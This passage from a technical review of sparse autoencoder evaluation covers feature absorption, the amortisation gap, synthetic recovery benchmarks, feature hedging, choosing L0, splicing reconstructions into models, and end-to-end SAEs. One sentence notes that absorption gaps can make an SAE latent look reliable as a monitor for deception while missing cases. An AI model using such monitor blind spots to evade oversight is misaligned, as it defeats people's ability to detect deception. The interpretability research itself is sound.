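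Chanin and colleagues prove that the training loss falls steadily on the way from the honest solution to the absorbed one. Let f₁ and f₂ be the parent and child directions, at right angles and of length 1, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The weights are

encoder: w₁ = f₁ − δf₂ and w₂ = f₂

decoder: d₁ = f₁ and d₂ = f₂ + δf₁

When only the parent is present, the activation is f₁, the latents' activations are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is f₁. When both are present, the activation is f₁ + f₂ and the latents' activations are 1 − δ and 1. The reconstruction is then

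(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

which is exact for every δ. If p₁₁ is the share of tokens with both features and p₁₀ the share with the parent alone, the average sum of activations is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

In the example, the sum falls from 0.12 at δ = 0 to 0.10 at δ = 1. If the SAE must keep its decoder directions at length 1, the child's latent has to fire at 1.41 to compensate, and the sum falls only to 0.108. The sum falls in both cases as long as the child ever occurs.

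The proof compares solutions along one path and doesn't show that training always follows it. It also assumes both features have constant strengths. A single latent can only add the two directions in a fixed proportion, so if their relative strength varies, the parent's latent must still fire weakly as a correction. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

They also found absorption in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, where one latent fires on most words that start with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" supplies the "starts with S" direction instead. Such gaps are especially harmful if someone uses a latent to monitor a model for a behaviour such as deception, because the latent looks reliable on the examples it detects.

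A TopK SAE has no penalty on activations, but absorption can still lower its reconstruction error. On every token where the child feature is active, absorption frees one of the k places for another latent. An SAE with absorption can therefore do better on the sparsity-reconstruction curve than one without it.

Agreement between SAEs may not reveal the problem either. Nelson and colleagues' theorem requires that, for any given latent, some pairs of tokens share that latent and no other. If the latents for a parent and child feature each fire whenever their feature is present, they can't satisfy this condition, because any two tokens that share the child latent also share the parent latent. After absorption the two latents never fire together, so the condition can hold for the absorbed dictionary even though it fails for the one without absorption.

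### The amortisation gap

Even with the right dictionary, an SAE may activate the wrong latents or give them the wrong strengths. Classical sparse coding finds the best code for each activation by solving a separate optimisation problem. An SAE instead learns one encoder and applies it to every activation in a single step, which takes far less computation but can be less accurate. This loss of accuracy compared with the best sparse code is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each activation.

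*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the usual encoder, a matrix multiplication followed by a simple nonlinearity, can't meet this standard when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active together. An example with three features in two dimensions shows why. Their directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ are spaced 120 degrees apart, so that d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, and at most two are active at once, with positive strengths. Every activation then has exactly one correct code.

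The encoder scores latent 1 by taking the inner product of the activation with some vector w. For the score to equal feature 1's strength, w · d₁ must be 1. The score must not change when feature 2 or feature 3 is also active, so w · d₂ and w · d₃ must both be 0. But the three directions sum to zero, so w · d₁ = −(w · d₂ + w · d₃) = 0, which contradicts the first requirement. A bias doesn't help if the strengths vary, because it shifts every score by the same amount. The same contradiction arises whenever features outnumber dimensions, because at least one direction is then a weighted sum of others.

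If the encoder uses the feature directions themselves, it gets each feature right when only that feature is active. But when features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, each scores only 0.5, because their directions partly cancel. The reconstruction is then half as long as it should be, even though the dictionary is perfect.

The gap can also make a wrong dictionary score better than the right one. The dictionary in this example could have three more latents, one for each pair of features, pointing along d₁ + d₂, d₁ + d₃ and d₂ + d₃. If the features always have strength 1, a TopK SAE with this larger dictionary and k = 1 reconstructs every activation perfectly. Half of its latents are combinations that the model doesn't represent as features, yet the SAE has lower error and is sparser than the correct dictionary with its one-step encoder.

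O'Neill and colleagues' worst-case theorem shows that a one-step encoder must fail on some codes, but it could still be accurate on nearly all activations that occur in practice. They discuss earlier results showing that such encoders can recover most codes with high probability if the codes come from a suitable random distribution and the encoder starts close to the true dictionary. Encoders that refine the code over several steps can avoid the theorem's limit, but they don't guarantee better features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that a more expressive encoder can use the overlap between directions to lower reconstruction error without learning the true features.

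### Structure in activations and features of the model

Bricken and colleagues worry that latents may reflect structure the network doesn't use. This could happen even if an SAE found the best possible sparse description of the activations. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, raises this as a general objection. It argues that methods which study activations in isolation are likely to find "features of the activations", which explain the activations' statistical structure, instead of the features the model's own computations use.

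To return to the red squares from the first section, suppose a layer represents colour (red or blue) and shape (square or circle), each with its own directions. An SAE could use one latent for each colour and each shape, with two active per token, or one for each of the four combinations, with one active per token. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, and sparsity favours the combinations. Suppose also that two models are identical up to this layer, but later layers use colour and shape separately in one model and respond to each combination separately in the other. Their activations at this layer are the same, so an SAE trained in the same way on either would learn the same latents. Those latents can match the variables that later layers use in at most one of the models.

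The natural reply is that later layers can compute things about the text at this point only from these activations and, through attention, from those of other tokens, so any feature the model goes on to use must be present in them somehow. Training also shapes the earlier and later layers together, which tends to favor earlier layers that arrange information in a form the later ones can use easily. If the earlier layers do arrange it this way, the structure of the activations is at least good evidence about the features.

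But a model may not use everything present in its activations, because later layers may ignore some directions. In the discussion below *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a reader objected that one could in principle detect that a space splits into independent parts, such as colour and shape, without looking at later layers. The reply was that the split may exist in the activations without the model using it, but that this is "not a knockdown argument", which seems right. The two imagined models show that activations alone aren't enough to determine which features a model uses, but they don't show how often trained language models differ from the sparsest description of their activations. Finding out requires evidence about the later layers, which an SAE's reconstruction loss doesn't provide.

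## Tests where the true features are known

Researchers can measure feature recovery directly if they choose the features themselves. They pick a set of directions, generate artificial activations by adding up a few of these directions at a time, and train an SAE on the activations alone, as they would with a language model. They can then compare the SAE's decoder directions with the ones they started from. Such experiments can show whether a good reconstruction score is a sign that the SAE has found the right features, but they can't reveal which features a language model has.

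### Measures of recovery

The simplest measure is the maximum cosine similarity from the first section, the cosine between a true feature and the closest decoder direction. Researchers usually count a feature as recovered if this cosine exceeds a threshold such as 0.8 or 0.9. Random directions also score well above zero. With 3,200 of them in 100 dimensions, the closest to any given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.35.

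The measure can also match one latent to several true features. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the SAE's decoder directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first latent has a cosine of 1 with the first feature and 0.8 with the second. With a threshold of 0.8, both features count as recovered, although the second has no latent of its own. For this reason, *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compares training methods only on data with the same degree of overlap between the true directions.

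The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) allows each latent to match only one feature. An algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, and the MCC is the average over the matched pairs:

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) × Σ |cos(dⱼ, fᵢ)| over matched pairs

where L is the number of latents and N the number of true features. In the example, the best matching pairs the first latent with the first feature (cosine 1) and the second latent with the second feature (cosine 0.6), so the MCC is 0.8. Despite its name, this version of the MCC compares directions and involves no Pearson correlation. It also doesn't penalise an SAE for having too few latents. If there are four times as many features as latents, an MCC of 1 still leaves three quarters of the features without a match.

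The F1 score measures whether a latent fires at the right times. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A latent can score perfectly on F1 or cosine similarity but not on the other. In the earlier example of feature absorption, the parent's latent had a cosine similarity of 1 with its feature but an F1 of 0.89, while the child's latent had an F1 of 1 but a cosine similarity of 0.71.

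### Good reconstruction with almost no features recovered

Korznikov and colleagues, who also compared SAEs with partly random ones on real activations, drew 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions. That is 32 features per dimension, whereas earlier synthetic studies typically used about two. In their first setting, every feature was active on 0.625% of samples, so an average of 20 features were active per sample. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data.

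The BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, counting a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity was above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs had similar results. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

TopK's success is surprising because a TopK SAE, unlike a BatchTopK SAE, can't follow changes in the true number of active features from sample to sample. This number has a standard deviation of about 4.5. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the success to TopK's hard limit on every sample, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions, but they did not test this explanation separately.

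Features also interfere with each other heavily in this setting. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in absolute value, so 20 active features add noise of about 0.45 to the score of any other latent, almost half the strength of a feature that is present. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, 20 active features would add only about 0.09. The same designs might therefore do better on a real model, though nobody knows how many features are active at once in Gemma.

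In the second setting, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million samples to 6 in 100, which is closer to the long tail of rare latents that researchers see in real SAEs. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Unequal frequencies explain much of the gap between variance explained and features recovered. The most frequent 8% of features produce about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain a large share of the variance while missing nearly all the other features. Unequal frequencies can't explain the whole gap, because it also appeared in the first setting, where all features were equally common.

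### A larger benchmark with hierarchy and correlation

SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, adds structure that real text probably has. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of them belong to 128 family trees. In these trees, a child can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Other features tend to be active together or apart, and some are active hundreds of times more often than others. On average, 34 features are active per sample. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents than the model has features.

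Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance but poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed similarly to each other and fell between the other two. Anyone who chose a design by its sparsity-reconstruction curve would therefore have picked one of the worst at recovering features.

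Even the Matryoshka SAEs reached an F1 of only about 0.88. Supervised probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. A linear method can therefore read information in the activations that the SAEs fail to extract. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because each had a firing threshold tuned for its feature, whereas an SAE latent counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero. Raising L0 improved the SAEs' recall but lowered their precision.

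Measures of recovery also don't always improve together. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary more between samples, MCC improved and F1 fell for every design. They attribute this to strong activations, which make a direction easier to find, and weak ones, which are hard to tell apart from interference. When features were more strongly correlated, explained variance rose for most designs and F1 fell slightly. Other researchers have used the benchmark to check evaluation metrics themselves, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

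### How Matching Pursuit gains from overlap

A standard SAE scores all its latents at once. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses them one at a time:

1. Take the inner product of the activation with every decoder direction and pick the latent with the highest score.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution from the activation.
3. Repeat with what is left, until k steps are complete.

Suppose a sample contains only one feature, along (0, 1), for which the SAE has no latent. The SAE does have latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), which match two other features, both absent. Matching Pursuit gives the first latent an activation of 0.8, which leaves a residual of (−0.48, 0.36). It then gives the second latent 0.576, which leaves a squared error of 0.028. The SAE has reproduced 97% of the sample's squared length with two latents that should both be off. A one-step encoder with the same directions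 would give both latents 0.8, counting their shared part twice, and its squared error would be 0.078.

Choosing latents in sequence reduces the reconstruction error caused by using the wrong ones, because each step corrects the excess or shortfall of earlier steps. With more directions per dimension, one of them is more likely to fit what remains. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by placing the same number of features in spaces of 256 to 1,536 dimensions. In smaller spaces, where the features overlapped more, explained variance rose for Matching Pursuit but fell for every other design. Matching Pursuit's MCC and F1 fell even as its explained variance rose. A method that narrows the amortisation gap can therefore reconstruct the activation better but identify its features less accurately.

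### Feature hedging: too few latents

An SAE with fewer latents than there are features can lower its error by blending features together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the smallest possible case, with two features and one latent. Let the parent feature lie along (1, 0) and the child along (0, 1), both with strength 1. The parent appears alone on 30% of samples and together with the child on 10%. The encoder and decoder share one direction l of length 1, so the squared error on a sample x is

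‖x‖² − (x · l)²

If the latent matches the parent exactly, the error is 0 when the parent is alone and 1 when the child is also present, which averages to 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. If the latent is tilted slightly towards the child, to (0.96, 0.28), the error is 1 − 0.96² = 0.078 on the parent alone and 2 − 1.24² = 0.462 on both together. The average is then 0.3 × 0.078 + 0.1 × 0.462 = 0.070, so the blended latent reconstructs better than the correct one. Its cosine with the parent is 0.96, so it would also pass a recovery test with a threshold of 0.9.

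A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because the blended latent fires on the same samples as the correct one. If the child can also appear without the parent, a strong enough penalty can prevent the blending, because the blended latent then fires more often than the correct one. When two features occur together less often than chance would predict, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other, and the penalty again doesn't prevent this. When the features are independent, the latent is correct, but the decoder bias includes a component of the feature that has no latent.

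The reconstruction loss causes hedging, which gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. Feature absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity instead, and gets worse as the SAE gets wider. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but are more prone to hedging, because the small dictionaries nested inside them are themselves narrow SAEs.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2B by taking trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents and continuing to train them, both with and without 64 added latents. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now got its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They measured this shift, minus the shift along random directions. It was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it didn't reach zero even in the widest. The measurement is indirect, since nobody knows whether the new latents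 match real features, but it shows that many latents' directions depend on which other latents the SAE has room for.

### "Sparse but wrong": too few active latents

The same blending can happen in an SAE that has a latent for every feature but can activate too few of them at once. Take two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with strength 1. They occur together on 30% of samples, each occurs alone on 10%, and neither occurs on the other 50%. The SAE has two latents but can activate only one per sample.

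| Sample | Share | Error with correct dictionary | Error with mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 30% | 1 | 0.04 |
| One feature alone | 20% | 0 | 0.36 |
| Neither | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Average error | | 0.30 | 0.084 |

The mixed dictionary has decoder directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Its reconstruction error is higher than the correct dictionary's when only one feature is active, but far lower on the more common samples where both are active. On average, its error is less than a third as large.

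Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the effect when L0 was only slightly wrong. They built data from five orthogonal features, with two active on average and one feature positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the feature correlated with them. Because this SAE started at the correct dictionary, a bad starting point can't explain the blending. With negative correlations, the added components were negative.

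A larger experiment had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. With an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct dictionary, although their latents bore little resemblance to the features. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. With an L0 of 18, it mixed some features again but kept many correct latents. An L0 that was too low, by contrast, affected every latent.

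These results undermine the use of the sparsity-reconstruction curve to rank designs. Below the true L0, a training method that found exactly the right features would score worse on the curve than one that blended them. Ranking designs this way also assumes that every L0 is a legitimate choice, but in these experiments only one gave the correct dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to find the right L0 without knowing the features. They take the inner product of each activation with every decoder direction, including those of inactive latents, rank the results, and look at a score below those of the latents that should be active. This score should be close to zero if the latents are pure, because most features are absent from any given sample, and higher if the latents are blends. In the 50-feature data, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 selected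 this way coincided with the best results at detecting labelled concepts, and they conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. However, the artificial features were at right angles to one another, so interference did not raise the scores of pure latents. In a real model, overlap between features would raise the score even if every latent were correct.

### Matching directions whose latents never fire

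A decoder direction can match a true feature almost perfectly even when its latent never fires for that feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions, and the network kept 22 of the features. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations and matched each feature to the decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine. To test each match, Bal presented the feature alone 500 times, checked whether the latent fired, and set the latent to zero to see whether the network's output for that feature dropped.

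With k = 4, all 22 features matched a latent with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90, but in two of these matches, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, the latent never fired for the feature. This happened because the network had stored some features in opposite pairs, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the SAE had learned one latent for each shared axis. Absolute cosine ignores the sign, so that latent matched both features. But the encoder sets negative scores to zero, so the latent fired on every sample of one feature and on no samples of its opposite.

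Setting such a latent to zero has no effect on the opposite feature because the latent is already off. But when Bal forced the latent on with a negative sign, that feature's output rose strongly while other outputs barely changed. The latent's direction could therefore be used to steer the network, even though the latent was useless for monitoring it.

The study's headline figure of 77% is the share of all 22 best-matching latents, 17 in total, that never fire in a deliberately poor SAE with k = 13. The abstract instead says that up to 77% of the features that pass the recovery threshold have latents that never fire. Only about 11% of the features passed in that SAE, so most of the 17 can't have been among them. In a rerun with stricter control over randomness, 18 of the 22 features passed, and 3 of their latents never fired. For the good SAE, the rate of latents that never fired was 2 in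 22 in both runs.

Among latents that did fire, those with a higher cosine tended to have a more specific effect on the output. The Pearson correlation between cosine and the logarithm of specificity was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one, so cosine similarity was a weaker guide in the SAE that most needed checking. Bal also tried the method on a published GPT-2 SAE, estimating directions for 83 concepts from example sentences. Only seven concepts matched a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5. One of those seven latents never fired, but seven is too few to estimate how often this happens.

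Part of this problem has a simple fix. The recovery formula that Korznikov and colleagues use keeps the sign, so a latent pointing the opposite way would not count as a match. The MCC uses absolute values, but its one-to-one matching prevents one latent from counting as a match for both members of a pair. Neither approach helps when a latent has the right direction and sign but fails to fire because other latents fire instead. Only a measure of firing, such as F1, would detect that.

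### Board games as a middle ground

A trained network may organise its activations differently from artificial ones generated by a formula. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, therefore used small language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello. The transcripts list only the moves, but the models predict legal moves so accurately that they must represent the board in some form. Linear probes can recover the position of the pieces from the models' activations almost perfectly, so properties such as "there is a knight on f3" are good candidates for known features. Chess has 768 such properties (64 squares times 12 types of piece) and Othello has 128.

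Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways:

- Coverage takes the latent with the best F1 for each property and averages these scores over all properties.
- Board reconstruction collects all latents that indicate a property with at least 95% precision on 1,000 games. It then predicts the board in 1,000 other games from whichever of these latents are active, and computes the F1 of the prediction.

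The best scores were:

| | Chess coverage | Chess board reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores with random weights show that the SAEs pick up something the models learned in training. The gap between coverage and board reconstruction indicates that most properties have no single latent that fires whenever they hold. Instead, several latents each fire reliably on some of the positions with, for example, a knight on f3, and together they cover most of those positions. An SAE can therefore preserve the information about the board without having one latent per property. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the model represents "knight on f3" as one feature or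 as part of many larger patterns. The success of the probes makes a single feature plausible, but a probe can also read a property that the model represents only as part of larger patterns.

The SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the usual measures, L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones had better coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage and board reconstruction were both highest around the bend of the sparsity-reconstruction curve, where a few more active latents no longer improve fidelity much. In these models the curve was therefore a reasonable guide for choosing L0, though not for comparing dictionary sizes.

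### How far the results carry over

In all the artificial datasets, every feature is a single direction, so good recovery on them is little evidence of how well SAEs handle circles or other curved shapes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and describe their benchmark as a minimum standard. SAEs are designed for linear features, so a design that fails when all features are linear is unlikely to work on a real model.

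That argument holds only if the artificial data is also easier than real activations in every other way, which is uncertain. Korznikov and colleagues' 100 dimensions probably produce more interference than a real residual stream. SynthSAEBench has less, with an average cosine of about 0.15 between a feature and its closest neighbour. Its developers estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would reach a similar overlap with a billion features. They also acknowledge that they don't know the right number of features or how strongly real features depend on one another.

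How the synthetic data is built affects which SAE design scores best. Matryoshka SAEs recovered under 10% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' long-tailed data, which has no hierarchy, but were the best design on SynthSAEBench, where two thirds of the features belong to a hierarchy. Their nested dictionaries push general features into the smallest dictionary, which suits data with parent and child features. The ranking on a real model therefore depends on how hierarchical the model's features are, which is one of the things researchers train SAEs to find out.

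The experiments also give researchers information they wouldn't have in practice. In Korznikov and colleagues' first setting, TopK recovered nearly all features when it had the right number of latents and the right L0. Someone training an SAE on a language model knows neither number. If the SAE is narrower than the model's set of features, there may be no single correct L0. On SynthSAEBench, 34 features were active on average, but an L0 of about 25 suited most designs, presumably because many of those features had no latent.

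## Tests that put the reconstruction back into the model

Artificial data can test a training method, but it can't show whether a particular SAE suits the language model it was trained on. To test that, researchers can splice the SAE's reconstructions into the model. They stop the model at one layer, replace the activation x with the reconstruction x̂, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. If the predictions barely change, x̂ has kept what the later layers need. Splicing therefore weights each error by its effect on the model, unlike the squared distance between x and x̂.

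The later layers receive only the reconstruction x̂, so the latent for red squares from the first section would pass this test perfectly. A good splicing result is direct evidence that the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour, but at most indirect evidence that the latents match the model's features.

### Measuring the change in predictions

The usual measure is the increase in cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. It ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two full sets of predictions:

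KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) ln( P(t) / Q(t) )

where P(t) is the original model's probability for token t, Q(t) is the probability after splicing, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is the correct one, the loss is 0.69 in both cases, so the increase is zero. The KL divergence is 0.42.

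Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, recommends KL divergence for this reason. A reader replied that changes among the wrong tokens may be noise that nobody needs to explain. Gurnee answered that KL divergence already gives little weight to tokens to which the original model assigned low probability. Another advantage of KL divergence is that it can't be negative. A spliced model predicts some tokens better than the original by luck, and in the average loss these gains cancel part of the damage elsewhere.

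### Loss recovered depends on the baseline

Many papers convert the loss increase into a percentage by comparing it with the damage from deleting the activation:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_original)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the spliced loss is 3.2, and setting the activation to zero gives a loss of 12.0. Loss recovered is then 8.8 / 9.0, or 97.8%. If researchers instead use the activation's mean as the baseline and get a loss of 6.0, loss recovered for the same SAE is 2.8 / 3.0, or 93.3%. The shortfall from 100% triples even though the spliced model hasn't changed.

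The baseline also makes it hard to compare SAEs at different places in a model. Zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the model has computed so far, while zeroing one MLP's output deletes only that MLP's contribution. If zeroing an MLP raises the loss from 3.0 to only 3.1, an SAE that raises it to 3.02 recovers 80%. That score is much lower than 97.8%, even though the SAE raised the loss by only a tenth as much.

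Gao and colleagues proposed stating the damage as lost training compute. Language models' loss falls predictably as developers use more compute for training, so researchers can estimate how much compute it would take to train a model as good as the spliced one. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss relative to zeroing, but the spliced GPT-4 was only as good as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The figures can differ this much because even a small reduction in loss takes a great deal of compute. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for instance, a rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.2 is equivalent to losing 72% of the training compute. The conversion requires a reliable scaling curve for the model, which outside researchers often lack.

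Another option is to report the raw increase in loss. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, under the name "delta LM loss", with explained variance as a secondary measure. On Qwen3-1.7B, explained variance was substantial at nearly every layer and hardly changed when the target L0 was doubled from 80 to 160, while the loss increase generally shrank. SAEs on the residual stream preserved predictions well in the first two layers, did markedly worse in layers 2 to 4, and then gradually improved.

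He and colleagues suggest that features are more mixed in layers 2 to 4, but they didn't test this. Massive activations might also contribute by inflating explained variance. A user choosing a layer from explained variance alone would have missed the problem. He and colleagues' summary curves also hide it because they average over all layers.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

Gurnee asked whether the size of an SAE's error predicts how much it harms the model. He used publicly released SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small and 2 million tokens of text. For each activation x, he drew a random vector at the same distance from x as the reconstruction x̂, then replaced x with each of the two separately. The SAE reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors, depending on the layer, and raised the loss by about two to four times as much.

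Several controls ruled out simple explanations. SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, but shortening x to the length of x̂ without changing its direction had almost no effect on predictions. SAEs also make related errors on neighbouring tokens, which might accumulate over a text, but when Gurnee replaced only one token's activation, the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage on that token as the random vector. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention blocks, the gap was much smaller, with ratios of 0.9 to 1.7.

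Gurnee offered several possible causes:

- Random vectors may be a poor baseline, because the model might ignore many directions in activation space.
- Some features may be active so often that the sparsity penalty leads the SAE to leave them out. Position in the text alone takes up about 20 dimensions in GPT-2, so an SAE would need about 20 active latents to represent it accurately.
- Some features may not be linear.
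- The SAEs may have had too little training, or an L0 that didn't suit every layer.
- GPT-2 may be unusual.

A reader argued that the result might even count in favour of SAEs. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a random error of length 1 typically changes the activation along any given direction by only 1/√768, or about 0.04. An error of the same length that consists of one missing feature changes the activation along that feature's direction by 1. If later layers disregard small changes, as they must to cope with interference between features, the random error has almost no effect. An SAE with the right directions but slightly wrong strengths would then make errors more harmful than random ones. Gurnee replied that this predicts a consistently large gap between SAE errors and random ones. But when Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random vectors each, some were about as harmful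 as a typical random vector and others were far worse.

Later work supported the suspicion about the baseline. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that two follow-up studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, found that the gap disappears when the activation is moved along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction. Such a difference lies along directions the model uses. SAE errors are therefore about as harmful as equally large changes in real content, so they aren't peculiarly bad, but one can't dismiss them as noise either. The original ratios mostly show how well GPT-2 tolerates random noise.

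### What the error consists of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark examined the error vector e = x − x̂ itself, using SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation:

e = Bx + nonlinear error

An SAE that lacks a latent for some direction makes an error that such a matrix can predict. In the first worked example, the SAE dropped the middle number of x = (3, 0.2, 2). If it always did so, the error would be (0, x₂, 0), and B could predict it perfectly. Errors that depend on which latents fire are harder to predict this way.

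The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. The share was lower for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents. Reversing the SAEs' tendency to shrink activations can't account for this, because the linear prediction would then point in the same direction as x, and its cosine similarity with x was only about 0.5.

The nonlinear error matters because larger SAEs may not remove it. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, it stayed at a roughly constant share of the activations' variance as the number of latents grew at a fixed L0. The total error fell because the linear part shrank. Gao and colleagues had found that reconstruction error seems to approach a floor above zero as SAEs get larger, and a constant nonlinear error would explain much of that floor. However, Engels and colleagues are extrapolating from the SAE sizes that Google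 released, and at other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat with more latents.

The linear part of the error seems to contain more features that the SAE hasn't learned than the nonlinear part does. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part. Latents from the linear part also had automated interpretability scores about five percentage points higher. These differences are small, so they are only weak evidence that the two parts differ in kind.

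Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to x̂ before splicing it into the model. In each case, the loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of the part they restored, so the model uses information in the nonlinear error that no latent accounts for.

Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions but replaced the encoder with an iterative method for choosing the latents for each activation, which should close part of the amortisation gap. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error barely changed. This suggests that most of the nonlinear error comes from the dictionary, or from the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions.

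### Training on the model's output

If the goal is to preserve the model's predictions, one can train the SAE for that directly. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced the reconstruction term in the training loss with the KL divergence between the original and spliced models' predictions. They kept the sparsity penalty and left the language model's weights fixed. They call the result an end-to-end SAE and refer to ordinary SAEs as local.

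They compared three SAEs at the sixth layer of GPT-2 small that did similar damage when spliced in. The third adds a term for the layers that follow:

| Training objective | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation (local) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output (end-to-end) | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

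The local SAE needs more than twice as many active latents as the end-to-end SAE to have the same effect on predictions. Neither a larger dictionary nor twice as much training data noticeably helped local SAEs. Braun and colleagues conclude that ordinary SAEs use part of their capacity on structure that has little effect on the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues had feared this.

Matching outputs also has a weakness, because different activations can produce the same output. Suppose the prediction depends only on the sum of two numbers in the activation. If the original activation is (1, 1) and an end-to-end SAE returns (2, 0), the output is identical and the KL divergence is zero, even though the later layers received different inputs. A researcher who studied the latents would wrongly conclude that the second number plays no part.

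Braun and colleagues saw signs of this. After they spliced in the end-to-end SAE, the activations at every later layer were much further from the originals than with the local SAE. End-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting weights also learned quite different directions, which means that many different dictionaries can produce nearly the same predictions. They then added the squared error at all later layers to the training loss. The later activations were then about as close to the originals as with the local SAE, though the new SAE was slightly less sparse. The directions also became similar between training runs again.

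The added term makes a different route less likely, but it still compares only the activations that occur on ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues could use effects on the output as an independent check, but an SAE trained on the output loses that check. For an end-to-end SAE, a small increase in loss mainly shows that training worked. Braun and colleagues accept that a measure can lose its value once it becomes a target, but argue that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible.

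### Replacement models and mechanistic faithfulness

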